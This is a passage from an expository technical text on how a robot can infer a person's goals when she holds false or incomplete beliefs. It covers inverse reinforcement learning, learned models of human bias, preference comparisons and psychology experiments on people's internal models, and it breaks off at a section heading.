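Some assumptions are unavoidable, so it matters how few a robot needs. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a robot can learn how a person errs instead of being told. Its example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the robot treats this as random error, it can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later.

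Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for the person's planner. The network takes in a map and a reward function and outputs behavior. Once it is trained, they can infer the person's reward function by adjusting the reward until the network's output matches what the person did. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tested two versions of the method, each with a further assumption. In one version, they gave the robot the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, and it learned the planner from those. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

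The simulated people walked around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some had false beliefs about the dynamics. The overconfident ones overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and the underconfident ones underestimated it. The table shows the reward the robot earned by planning for the goals it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann-rational | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, no rewards known |
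|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, with random errors | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner did better on average, but most of the gain came from people with other biases, such as giving in to a nearby temptation. For people with false beliefs, the version with no known rewards roughly matched whichever fixed assumption worked better, which is useful because a designer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. In these tests, random errors did far more damage than false beliefs when the robot wasn't expecting them. A robot can also score well on this measure by finding the best square, even if it misjudges the others.

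The clearest illustration of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is the result for a robot that did not assume near-optimality. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on optimal behavior and learned the network and the rewards together from scratch, the average fell from 86.4 percent to 2.6 percent.

The robot also did worse when it had to learn the planner. With an optimal demonstrator and an exact planning algorithm in place of the network, it earned 98.1 percent of the maximum reward. With a learned network, it earned about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, robots would need both data and built-in knowledge of human biases. They did not test the method on real people.

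### Fixing the goal or the belief

Economists have long known that choices alone can't fully reveal the reasons behind them. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that a standard economic model of repeated choice and a standard form of IRL produce identical behavior from the same rewards, so results about what behavior can reveal carry over from one field to the other. By Rawat and Rust's count, a complete record of someone's policy in a world with 100 states and 4 actions supplies only 300 independent numbers, far fewer than are needed to describe her beliefs about the world's dynamics.

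Economists usually assume that the person's beliefs are correct and fix the reward for one action in each state. For instance, a study of people who read serialized fiction sets the reward for stopping to 0. These assumptions leave exactly 300 unknown rewards, which the 300 numbers determine. But a perfect fit is no evidence that the assumptions are right because, as Rawat and Rust point out, an analyst can always explain behavior perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In the drinks machine example, that explanation would be that she simply likes pressing left.

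Sometimes an analyst can instead fix the goal and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could then infer how servers thought each serve direction would affect their chances of winning. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve less well than they could. This conclusion depends on the server caring only about that game and not, for example, about saving energy for the next one. Few situations outside sport and games have a goal this clear.

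A robot can also ask the human what she believes. Suppose it asks which button gives coffee, and her answer matches her belief 95 percent of the time. If she says "left", the probability that she has the buttons reversed rises from 0.10 to 0.68. After several presses of left, the probability that she wants coffee also settles at 0.68. Her answer about the buttons helps the robot interpret every later press, whereas asking which drink she wanted would have helped with only one drink.

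Asking people about their beliefs works less well when they can't put into words the model they use to plan. In the route-planning trial by Shaheen, West and Zhang, answers to a direct question about the risk of slipping accounted for only part of the instructions' effect. The robot must also know which belief to ask about, which is easy with two buttons but much harder in a kitchen.

### Watching the person in several environments

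Even when a person's beliefs are correct, her behavior in one environment fits many reward functions. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

She now gets an expected bonus for reaching a state and loses it when she leaves, so her best behavior stays the same. But the bonus depends on T, so if the dynamics change while r′ stays fixed, the bonus and the loss no longer cancel, and the two reward functions lead to different behavior. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies her rewards up to a constant.

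*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to collect. The robot first tries each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about. After the initial phase, the worst loss across the available environments provably falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are.

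In one test, the robot could choose among 100 mazes. A robot that skipped the initial phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as one that went through the mazes in order learned from 100. The one that skipped the phase often chose mazes where the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, so the robot can infer that she doesn't care about any of the squares she can reach.

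All of this assumes that the demonstrator knows how each environment works. The guarantees extend to demonstrators who aren't quite optimal, but the possible loss grows the further they are from optimal. Someone who thinks the buttons are reversed is far from optimal, because they get the wrong drink 88 percent of the time.

Changing the environment may not help if her beliefs are unknown. Suppose an engineer swaps the wires, so that the left button now gives coffee. If nobody tells the human, she keeps pressing left, and so would a tea drinker who knew the old wiring. If the engineer tells her about the swap, she changes her mind about both buttons and presses right, and so would the tea drinker. In both cases the robot still assigns a probability of 0.10 to her wanting coffee. A new machine with clear labels would settle the question if the robot knew she had read them, because it would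 then know what she believed.

The robot can sometimes infer her goal from partial knowledge of her beliefs. Suppose the machine runs out of coffee, she knows it, and the robot knows that she knows. If she wants coffee, neither button is useful to her, so in the Boltzmann model she presses each half the time. A tea drinker who knows the wiring still presses left 88 percent of the time. If she presses each button five times, the probability that she wants coffee rises from 0.10 to 0.89. As with a maze that has no path to the goal, her options are equally useless if she wants coffee, so the robot doesn't have to know what she thinks about the wiring.

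### Showing people what happened

Another way around the problem is to stop relying on actions whose results a person has to predict. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study a robot that shows someone two short recordings and asks which she prefers. One shows the robot pressing the left button and drinking tea, and the other shows it pressing the right button and drinking coffee. If she wants the robot to have coffee, she can choose the second recording whatever she previously believed about the buttons, because she has seen which drink each one produced.

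Beliefs affected this kind of comparison in Shaheen, West and Zhang's trial, but their participants compared planned routes and never saw the results. Beliefs can still matter with real recordings, because a recording has to stop somewhere and people care about what happens next. A chess player who compares two unfinished games will prefer the one with the better position. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a recording by its bootstrapped return:

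score = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

The sum covers the rewards shown in the recording. V(s_T) is the reward she expects after the recording's last state, s_T, and her estimate may be completely wrong. The Boltzmann formula, applied to the scores of two recordings, gives the chance that she picks one over the other.

The main example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid that the human may wrongly think wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. To put numbers on a version of it, suppose a row of seven squares has treasure worth 10 points at the right-hand end. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot starts on the second square from the left.

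| | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shown in the recording | −1 | −2 |
| Expected afterward, if she thinks the row wraps around | 9 | 7 |
| Expected afterward, if she thinks it ends in a wall | 4 | 7 |
| Score, if she thinks the row wraps around | 8 | 5 |
| Score, if she thinks it ends in a wall | 3 | 5 |

A person who thinks the row wraps around prefers the step to the left. A robot that assumes she knows about the wall and judges each move by how close it comes to the best one available will infer that she finds going left highly rewarding. A robot that uses the bootstrapped return can instead learn a high value V for the leftmost square without changing the reward function. It then discards V and plans with the rewards and its own knowledge of the wall.

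### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a person's mistaken beliefs can be separated from her goals if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function represents her preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she imagines every recording continuing under the same policy and dynamics, and prefers one recording to another exactly when she prefers the complete future she imagines following from it. In this imagined future, the starting state must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

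Under the Alignment Theorem, some reward function and some V together account for all the human's choices, and in any such pair the reward function correctly represents her preferences over complete futures. This holds however wrong the imagined dynamics are. They affect V and can shift every reward by the same amount, but such a shift doesn't change which future is better.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the second axiom is itself a normative assumption. It rules out the possibility that the person always picks the recording she likes less, which no set of her choices could disprove.

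Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One knew the grid had walls, and the other thought it wrapped around. The robot recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Learning was much slower when the researchers made V two, four or eight times as large, because expectations about the future then outweighed the rewards in the recordings. It was faster when both recordings ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

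### How much the second axiom demands

Taken literally, the second axiom excludes some reasonable people. One is a person who judges recordings only by the rewards they show, so that V is 0 everywhere. Suppose the reward is 1 for being in a good state and -1 for being in a bad state. She prefers a recording that collects the 1 and then moves to the bad state over one that stops in the good state before collecting anything. No imagined future can justify this preference, because anyone who continues from the good state will collect the same 1 and can't end up anywhere worse. The axiom also seems to exclude someone who thinks a robot may break permanently, since where it starts could then have permanent effects.

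Marklund and Van Roy deal with the first case by adding a fictitious state with zero value, to which everything moves when the recording ends. The same device can accommodate any V if the move to that state gives her a reward of V(s) once and nothing after that. A robot that breaks permanently is then no problem, as long as she assigns a finite value to the damage.

The demanding part of the repaired axiom is that her expectations depend only on the last state of the recording. This is likely to fail when a recording contradicts what she believes. Suppose the woman with the delivery cart thinks the bridge is open, and that her parcel would take three minutes to arrive by the bridge and six by the tunnel. One recording shows the cart driving up to the bridge, finding it closed and returning to the junction. Another shows it waiting at the junction for the same length of time. Both recordings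 end with the cart at the junction, but she expects the delivery to take six more minutes after the first and only three after the second.

The robot's model has a single V for the junction, so it has to attribute her preference to the rewards. It may conclude that she dislikes having the cart near the bridge, and avoid the bridge even after it reopens. The method is therefore least reliable when she learns something from a recording, which will happen often if she has false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to someone who is unsure about the dynamics and learns from what she sees. The robot would then have to keep track of her beliefs, which V had made unnecessary.

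Her expectations about the robot can cause the same problem. If a recording shows the robot wandering, she may expect it to keep wandering and so rate the recording lower, although the axiom requires her to imagine the same behavior after every recording.

People may also judge recordings differently. Gong and Zhang assumed that people rate a robot by how closely it does what they think it should do. In an earlier model of comparisons, people judge each move by how far it falls short of the best one. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people with false beliefs judge moves this way, their own method also mistakes beliefs for goals. In the row of seven squares, it would infer a reward for stepping left off the edge. They cite evidence from earlier experiments that people consider future rewards when making comparisons, but this evidence fits both ways of judging. Their simulated people all chose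 by the rule that the robot assumed.

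## Do people act well by wrong models of the world?

Many methods for interpreting behavior assume that a person plans well with a model of the world that may be wrong. Reddy and colleagues use this assumption to infer a person's false belief, and Tian and colleagues use it to teach people a more accurate one. If a person's mistakes have some other cause, these methods will wrongly attribute them to a false belief.

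Suppose the woman who steers the delivery cart keeps turning too late at a corner. She may think the cart responds faster than it does, but at least five other explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Why she turns late | What would point to it instead of a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Her timing varies | She turns early about as often as late |
| Limited planning | She thinks about the corner only when she reaches it | She predicts the cart's path correctly and improves if someone warns her earlier |
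| Habit | She turns where she always has | She makes the same move when it no longer suits her destination |
| Different costs | She finds early, careful steering tiring | She improves when a clean turn earns more |
| Changing beliefs | She is still learning how the cart responds | Her errors change with practice |

Limited planning includes cases where a person knows a fact but leaves it out of her plan to save effort. Several explanations can be true at once, so researchers usually ask how much each one explains that the others don't.

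### Physics on paper and in action

In 1981, Caramazza, McCloskey and Green showed college students pictures of a pendulum and asked them to draw the path the ball would take if someone cut the cord. Donley and Ashcraft (1992), in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, report that 75 percent of the students got it wrong. Results like this suggest that people have a false model of motion, but they don't show that people act on it.

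In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul analyzed how 32 students did on the drawing task and two computer games. In one game, the students moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the cord. In the other, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut. The screen hid the ball's fall and showed only whether it had landed in the bucket. All three tasks depend on the same physics, so someone with a single false model should make matching mistakes in all of them.

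The students' mistakes in their drawings did not match their mistakes in the games. The researchers compared five models of how students played the games. One described a player who uses Newton's laws but is unsure how far away the pendulum is and gradually loses track of the hidden ball. The other four used wrong rules, such as that the ball drops straight down. The Newtonian model explained the games much better than any of the others and was the best model for 24 of the 32 students, but only 5 of those 24 drew roughly correct paths. The other eight students' play fit a wrong rule better, but none of them drew paths that followed the same rule.

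One possible reason is that the students saw the pendulum move in the games but not on paper. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, had found that adults judge paths better when they see the motion. But when Smith and colleagues tested another 67 students and showed some of them a moving pendulum before they drew, those students changed only their estimates of the ball's speed and didn't use better physical principles.

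So a belief that a robot infers from one task may not be the belief the person uses in another. False physics can also guide what people do, as it did in a study diSessa describes in *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics*. He watched elementary school pupils steer an object on a computer screen that obeyed Newton's laws. They expected it to move in whatever direction they had last pushed it, and an undergraduate who had studied physics used many of the same strategies.

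The pendulum games also show that a consistent error need not come from a false belief. Students tended to put the bucket too near the middle of the screen when catching, and often overshot it when releasing. The Newtonian model predicted both patterns, because random errors don't always cancel. An object falls about 5t² meters in t seconds. If a person is equally likely to estimate a one-second fall at 0.8 or 1.2 seconds, for example, her time estimates are right on average, but her predicted distances average 5.2 meters instead of 5. A robot that attributed every consistent error to a false belief would wrongly conclude that she slightly overestimates gravity.

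The Newtonian model allowed for some false beliefs. To account for uncertainty about the pendulum's distance, the researchers estimated from the data how strong gravity seemed to the players. A player who knew the right laws but misjudged the scale could therefore still count as using accurate physics.

### A monkey's model of a cursor

The most direct evidence that false models cause errors comes from two rhesus monkeys. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, trained them to move a computer cursor to targets using only their brain activity. A brain-computer interface converted the activity of tens of neurons into movement by the rule

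x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t + b

where x_t is the cursor's position and velocity and u_t is the recorded activity. The researchers set A, B and b, so they knew the real dynamics exactly. The monkeys succeeded on nearly every trial, usually in under a second, but sometimes by a roundabout path.

Golub and colleagues first checked that the monkeys were predicting the cursor's current position. Visual feedback took 100 to 133 milliseconds to affect a monkey's commands, yet the commands pointed at the target most accurately from where the cursor was at that moment, and less accurately from where the monkey had last seen it. The researchers then estimated a second version of A, B and b for each session to represent how the monkey thought its activity moved the cursor. They assumed the monkey always aimed straight at the target from where it believed the cursor was.

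These internal models explained about 65 percent of the cursor's aiming errors on trials not used to fit them (70 percent for one monkey and 59 percent for the other). Some roundabout paths that had looked like lapses of attention were straight lines in the monkey's own model.

The errors could also have come from noise in the monkeys' commands, so the researchers simulated a monkey with a correct internal model and noise like that in the recordings. The simulated monkey's errors were larger when judged by the inferred model than by the real rule, while the real monkeys' errors were smaller. The researchers also confirmed that the monkeys could easily produce movements in every direction, so the errors did not come from an inability to give the right commands. However, their method cannot represent a preference for a curved path and would count it as a false belief.

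The method failed when the researchers gave it only the cursor's movements. Many patterns of brain activity produce the same movement, so the movement alone doesn't reveal which pattern the monkey chose. A robot that records someone's key presses can learn more about what she intended than one that records only where the cart went, because the key presses are her commands. But key presses still reveal much less about intent than the brain activity Golub and colleagues recorded.

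### Separating beliefs from noise and effort

Without brain recordings, researchers can still fit several models to the same behavior and see which additions improve the predictions. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) did this with data from earlier experiments in which people and animals tracked a moving target. In one of them, three people used a mouse to follow a blurry blob that moved at random. Inverse optimal control looks for the costs and beliefs under which a person's movements would be the best available.

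They compared four models, each including the previous one as a special case. In the simplest, the person makes errors only in seeing the target. The second adds errors in moving the mouse, and the third adds a preference for less effort. In the fourth, the person may also be wrong about how the target moves. In the third and fourth models, the person balances distance from the target against effort, as in Tian and colleagues' robot-arm study. Someone who lags behind the target may find movement effortful or may think the target moves less than it does. These two causes produce different patterns over a long enough recording, and in simulations the researchers could recover the correct values for both.

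The fourth model predicted the behavior of all three people best, even after a correction for its extra flexibility. Two of them behaved as though the blob had some momentum, although each of its steps was independent of the last. The fourth model also did best in two other experiments, where participants tracked targets with a finger or their eyes, except for one person whose behavior fit accurate beliefs better. The finger study had only three participants, and the eye study had only one person, two monkeys and a marmoset.

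Simulations also showed that a model can misjudge one cause of error when it leaves out another. If the simulated person disliked effort but the model had no term for this, the model overestimated how badly she saw. The Lunar Lander study could contain the same kind of mistake, because its model had no term for slow reactions.

Straub and Rothkopf could check their estimates of visual error against an independent measurement, because the same three people had taken a standard vision test with the same blobs, in which they only had to say which way the position differed. At all but the lowest contrast, the simplest model's estimate averaged 3.5 times the test's figure, while that of the fourth model, which includes costs and beliefs, averaged 2.4 times. The remaining gap suggests that the fourth model is still missing something. There was no similar check on the estimated beliefs, because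 nobody asked the participants how they thought the blob moved.

### Beliefs that change during the task

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's internal model stays fixed. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the controls keep changing. Fifteen people used a joystick to travel through a virtual landscape to a spot they had seen for one second. On some trials the joystick mostly set their speed, as in ordinary driving. On others it mostly set their acceleration, so their movement responded sluggishly, as if on ice. Participants could see the ground moving, feel the motion of their seat, or both. Each completed about 1,450 trials, and nobody told them how close they had come to the spot.

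They adjusted to the controls, but not enough, and traveled farther when the controls were sluggish. The researchers explained this with a person who combines what she senses with what she expects. If τ measures how sluggish the controls are, then

estimated log τ = w × actual log τ + (1 − w) × expected log τ

where w is the weight she gives to her senses. The average fitted values imply a w of about 0.51 when participants could only see the motion and 0.08 when they could only feel it. Suppose a person expects a τ of 1.8 seconds and the real value is 3. She will estimate 2.3 seconds by sight but only 1.9 by feel, so in the dark she will brake too little and overshoot.

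When the researchers recalculated each journey using the estimated τ, the participants' errors no longer depended on the controls. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the researchers had chosen its parameters to make those errors small. Comparing it with rival models is more informative. A person who ignored the changes in τ and assumed it was constant would have behaved much like the participants in the dark, but not like those who could see. A person who reused her estimate from the previous trial with visual cues did not match the data in the dark, and a person who reacted to her senses without estimating τ did not match the data overall. So these participants seem to have acted on false beliefs, but the beliefs were reasonable guesses from poor evidence, and they changed from trial to trial.

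Xaq Pitkow, one of the researchers on this study, has also worked with Paul Schrater and others on a general method called inverse rational control. It assumes that a person or animal acts optimally given its own model of a task, then searches for the model and rewards that make the observed behavior most likely. The method can help work out what a false belief might be, but because it assumes rational action, a good fit supports that assumption only if other explanations fit worse.

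Longer training can change the form of a belief as well as its details. Török, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*, had 25 people press keys to match a symbol that appeared in one of four places. Every second position followed a repeating pattern of four, and the rest were random. Nobody told them about the pattern. The researchers used response times to infer what each person expected next, since people respond faster to what they expect.

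On the first day, people behaved as though each position depended only on the one before, which was wrong. Over eight days most moved toward the real pattern, though at very different speeds, and at least one kept the simpler belief throughout. The researchers then used the inferred beliefs to predict when people would press the wrong key, which the beliefs had not been fitted to. A person's inferred model had ranked the actual position as the likeliest on 46 percent of correct presses and 17.5 percent of wrong ones. Many apparent slips therefore happened when the person expected a different position.

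On the ninth day the researchers introduced a new pattern, and on the tenth they alternated it with the old one. Each set of beliefs, old and new, predicted responses better when its own pattern was running. A person can evidently keep two models and switch between them, so a robot that learned only one would have the wrong model about half the time. These results don't clearly separate belief from habit, though, because someone who has practiced a sequence for eight days will move faster when it continues and make mistakes when it doesn't out of habit alone.

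### Comparing inferred beliefs with what people say

In some tasks, researchers can ask people how they think the task works. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2012), 25 people learned to fly a spaceship with unlabeled buttons. Each button either usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random. Between periods of experimenting, participants planned a series of presses to reach a given destination, and could use menus to record what they thought each button did.

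The goal is known, as in Reddy and colleagues' training tasks, and the method uses the button presses to assign a probability to each possible belief. In 73 percent of the flight plans, the most probable belief matched what the participant had said. When the presses fit several beliefs equally well, the method tended to spread its probability over all of them. Because the destinations varied, a habit of pressing the same buttons would not explain the results. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), a longer account of the research, reports two laboratory experiments in which the method was about as accurate as people who watched the same actions.

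Rafferty and colleagues also analyzed an educational game in which 127 students from seven schools played a microbe that had to survive. The students bought mitochondria and chloroplasts, which supply a cell with energy. The method inferred how many of each the students thought best from their purchases, and these inferred beliefs predicted their scores on a later biology test. Because the test measured general understanding, it confirms that the inferences were informative but not that any particular one was right.

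Stated and inferred beliefs agreed much better in the spaceship study than in the pendulum study. One likely reason is that the spaceship participants had just learned a few simple rules they could put into words, whereas people learn to catch things long before they can describe how. People's stated beliefs about probability may also agree with the beliefs they act on. In *Neural substrates of cognitive biases during probabilistic inference*, people whose stated estimates leaned toward one option also tended to lean toward it in their choices.

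Asking people about their beliefs also has problems. Donley and Ashcraft describe a physics test that told students to draw "one or more arrows" for the forces on a coin and to make the arrows longer for larger forces. The right answer was a single arrow, but the wording suggested several. They also suspect that some students who gave up a false belief in long interviews were learning from the interviewer or just agreeing.

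Even good questions and careful models can leave two explanations equally likely. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, shows that a designer can predict how much a game will reveal about its players before anyone plays it. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

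### From joysticks to medicine, money and politics

These experiments are good evidence that false models cause some human errors and most of the monkeys' errors. Such evidence is possible because the researchers know what the participant wants, the false belief consists of a few numbers or a simple rule, and the participant repeats the task hundreds or thousands of times. Török and colleagues, for example, needed ten blocks of 85 key presses to estimate one person's beliefs on one day.

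The tasks also make some rival explanations unlikely. Moving a cursor straight to a target takes almost no planning, so limited planning can't explain much of the error. This makes the results easier to interpret, but we can't use them to judge how often limited planning causes errors in decisions about a mortgage or a long course of treatment. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a review, recommends experiments with longer sequences of actions and uncertain outcomes, which would be closer to ordinary life.

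Someone who keeps all her savings in cash may expect shares to fall soon, or she may know the odds but hate the thought of a loss, or she may have opened the account at 18 and never looked at it again. A robot that doesn't know her goal can't work out which by watching her make the choice many times, because she makes it only a few times in her life and waits years for the result. It could learn more than her bank statements show by asking what she expects shares to do and whether she would move the money if someone else filled in the forms.

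Politics is a harder case still, because a voter almost never sees what would have happened if she had voted differently, so experience does little to correct her. What she says about the economy may also express party loyalty as much as a forecast. This second problem doesn't arise in the tasks above, because a monkey or a student at a joystick gains nothing by professing a belief.

*Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* (Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner, 2024) uses false beliefs to explain compulsive handwashing. It simulates people preparing a meal for guests, who can cook, wash their hands or check whether their hands are clean. Each simulated person acts sensibly on her own beliefs, which can be wrong in many ways. The paper compares 5,000 who wash or check compulsively with 5,000 who don't. The compulsive group underestimates the chance that washing works by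 37 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for the others. The groups don't clearly differ in any other belief, including how bad they think it would be to make the guests ill.

The simulation shows that a single false belief could produce the behavior, but not that it does in patients. Rigoux and colleagues point out that cause and effect are hard to separate in this disorder, because healthy people who have to check something repeatedly also begin to doubt it. If a patient's doubts come from her checking, a robot that reassured her that her hands were clean would not address the cause.

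## What happens when the human's picture of the world leaves things out?

In most of the examples so far, the person was wrong about something she had considered. She mixed up two buttons, or overestimated the risk of an accident. People also leave things out. The woman with the delivery cart may know about the tunnel but not think of it when she plans her route, may never have heard of it, or may be unable to see that the cart's battery is low. Only the case where she doesn't think of the tunnel is easy to treat as a wrong transition function.

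### Simplifying a task in order to plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people control what they leave out. Someone crossing a living room might plan around the coffee table and ignore the couch. Ho and colleagues call such a simplified version of a task a construal. They describe the full task as a collection of cause-effect relationships, such as "walking into the couch stops you", and a construal c as a subset of them. The person plans with the dynamics

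T_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ product of φ_i(s′ | s, a) over every relationship i in c

where φ_i gives the probabilities that relationship i would assign by itself. She makes her plan with T_c but carries it out in the real room, so the value of a construal is

value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan under the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in reality, and |c| is the number of relationships she has to think about. If ignoring the couch would make her walk into it and lose 5, she should include it, because thinking about it subtracts only 1. If the couch stands in a corner that no sensible route passes, she should leave it out.

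To test this, the researchers had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that were worth including according to the theory. They might have remembered whatever lay near their path, so the researchers designed further mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. After each of these mazes, 78 people chose which of two obstacles had been there. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. When the researchers combined the theory's predictions with ten rival predictors, removing the theory's predictions weakened the fit more than removing any of the others.

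These experiments measure memory, which is only indirect evidence of how people planned. They also don't show how people find a good construal, a question Ho and colleagues leave to later research. Calculating the best one from the formula means testing each simplified plan against the full task, which is more work than planning with the full task once.

The theory could still be useful to a robot, because it narrows the range of possible beliefs. With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible construals, whereas an unrestricted internal model could be almost anything. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to driving. A driver who considers only the car she is overtaking may hit another in the passing lane, so a construal that includes both cars is worth more. The method infers what a person attends to from how she drives.

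### Alice and the bakery

Rane and colleagues show how an omission can mislead an observer about someone's goal. Alice wants coffee and would rather get it from a bakery than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through a building. She doesn't realize that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

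Their remedy is to infer her reward function R and her construed dynamics T̃ together from her path ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Ordinary IRL sets T̃ equal to the real dynamics. The formula is again a joint inference of goals and beliefs, but over only a few possible beliefs. The researchers drew three grids containing solid blocks, some of which had notches, shown as lighter squares, that a person could walk through. Each simulated walker either knew about the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either a pink or a yellow goal.

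The hard case is a walker who prefers pink but ignores notches. She goes to pink in one grid and to yellow in the other two, where reaching pink requires a notch. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method inferred that she preferred pink. To see why, suppose that a walker who thinks she can reach both goals picks her favorite 95 percent of the time, and that one who thinks she can reach only yellow always goes there.

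| Explanation | Pink in the first grid | Yellow in the other two | All three paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, knows about notches | 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Prefers yellow, knows about notches | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the four explanations start out equally likely, the probability that she prefers pink is 0.91. A robot that considers only the first two rows puts it at 0.05. The 0.91 depends on the first grid, because she can reach pink there without a notch. From the other two grids alone, the joint method would give only 0.35.

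Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether she knew about the notches.

| Walker | People who inferred the right goal |
|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |

People's judgments of the goals correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and at 0.76 with standard IRL, though each figure is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that notches were hard to see and that a walker who overlooked them might think a goal was out of reach. The study therefore shows that people can allow for an omission once someone has pointed it out, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The robot had the same advantage because the researchers programmed it to consider notches.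 They acknowledge that real settings have countless other features that a person might overlook.

Alice also seems to leave out the unlocked building because she doesn't know about it, not because she is simplifying efficiently. Knowing about it would get her better coffee, so someone who balanced effort against results would include it. A robot that expected people to leave out only details that are not worth the effort of including would start with too little confidence in the right explanation.

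### When the robot distinguishes more states

Alice and the observer disagree about which squares she can cross, but they have the same squares in mind. The two players' models can also contain different states. Suppose a woman who uses the drinks machine has never heard of descaling fluid, which cleans its pipes. In her model, the machine produces coffee, tea or nothing. The robot's model also includes which cup the drink is in and whether there is any descaling fluid in it.

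Let f be a function that takes each of the robot's states to the one state that she would count it as. If her reward function is r_H, the robot can use

r_R(s) = r_H(f(s))

| Robot's state | Her state | Reward carried over | Her reward if she understood the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in a blue cup | Coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee in a white cup | Coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee containing descaling fluid | Coffee | 1 | −100 |
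| Tea | Tea | 0 | 0 |

The method works for the cups, since she doesn't care about their color, but it fails for the fluid. Suppose someone has just descaled the machine, and the robot can either serve coffee at once or spend one step rinsing the pipes. With a discount factor of 0.9, contaminated coffee now is worth 1 and clean coffee later is worth 0.9, so the robot serves the contaminated coffee. It has learned her reward correctly for every state she can name, and watching her make more choices between coffee and tea wouldn't help. An expectation set would have the same gap, because she can only set conditions on states she recognizes.

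The robot knows that f maps two of its states to one of hers, so it can at least identify where the danger is. It could ask her about the difference before acting. But any two cups of coffee differ in thousands of ways, and the robot needs some idea of which differences people tend to care about in order to choose a sensible question.

Merging states can also spoil her predictions. Suppose the water tank holds enough for four cups, and someone refills it each time the machine fails. A person who doesn't know about the tank will find that the machine works four times in five and may put the failures down to chance. Her 80 percent is right on average and wrong for every single press, because the first four always work and the fifth never does. Her merged states predict as well as the robot's only if

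Σ T_R(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′ with f(s′) = h′,

is the same for every robot state s that she counts as h, whatever the action a and her next state h′. A full tank and an empty one break this condition. A robot that assumed she knew about the tank might see her press the button on an empty machine and conclude that she didn't want a drink.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

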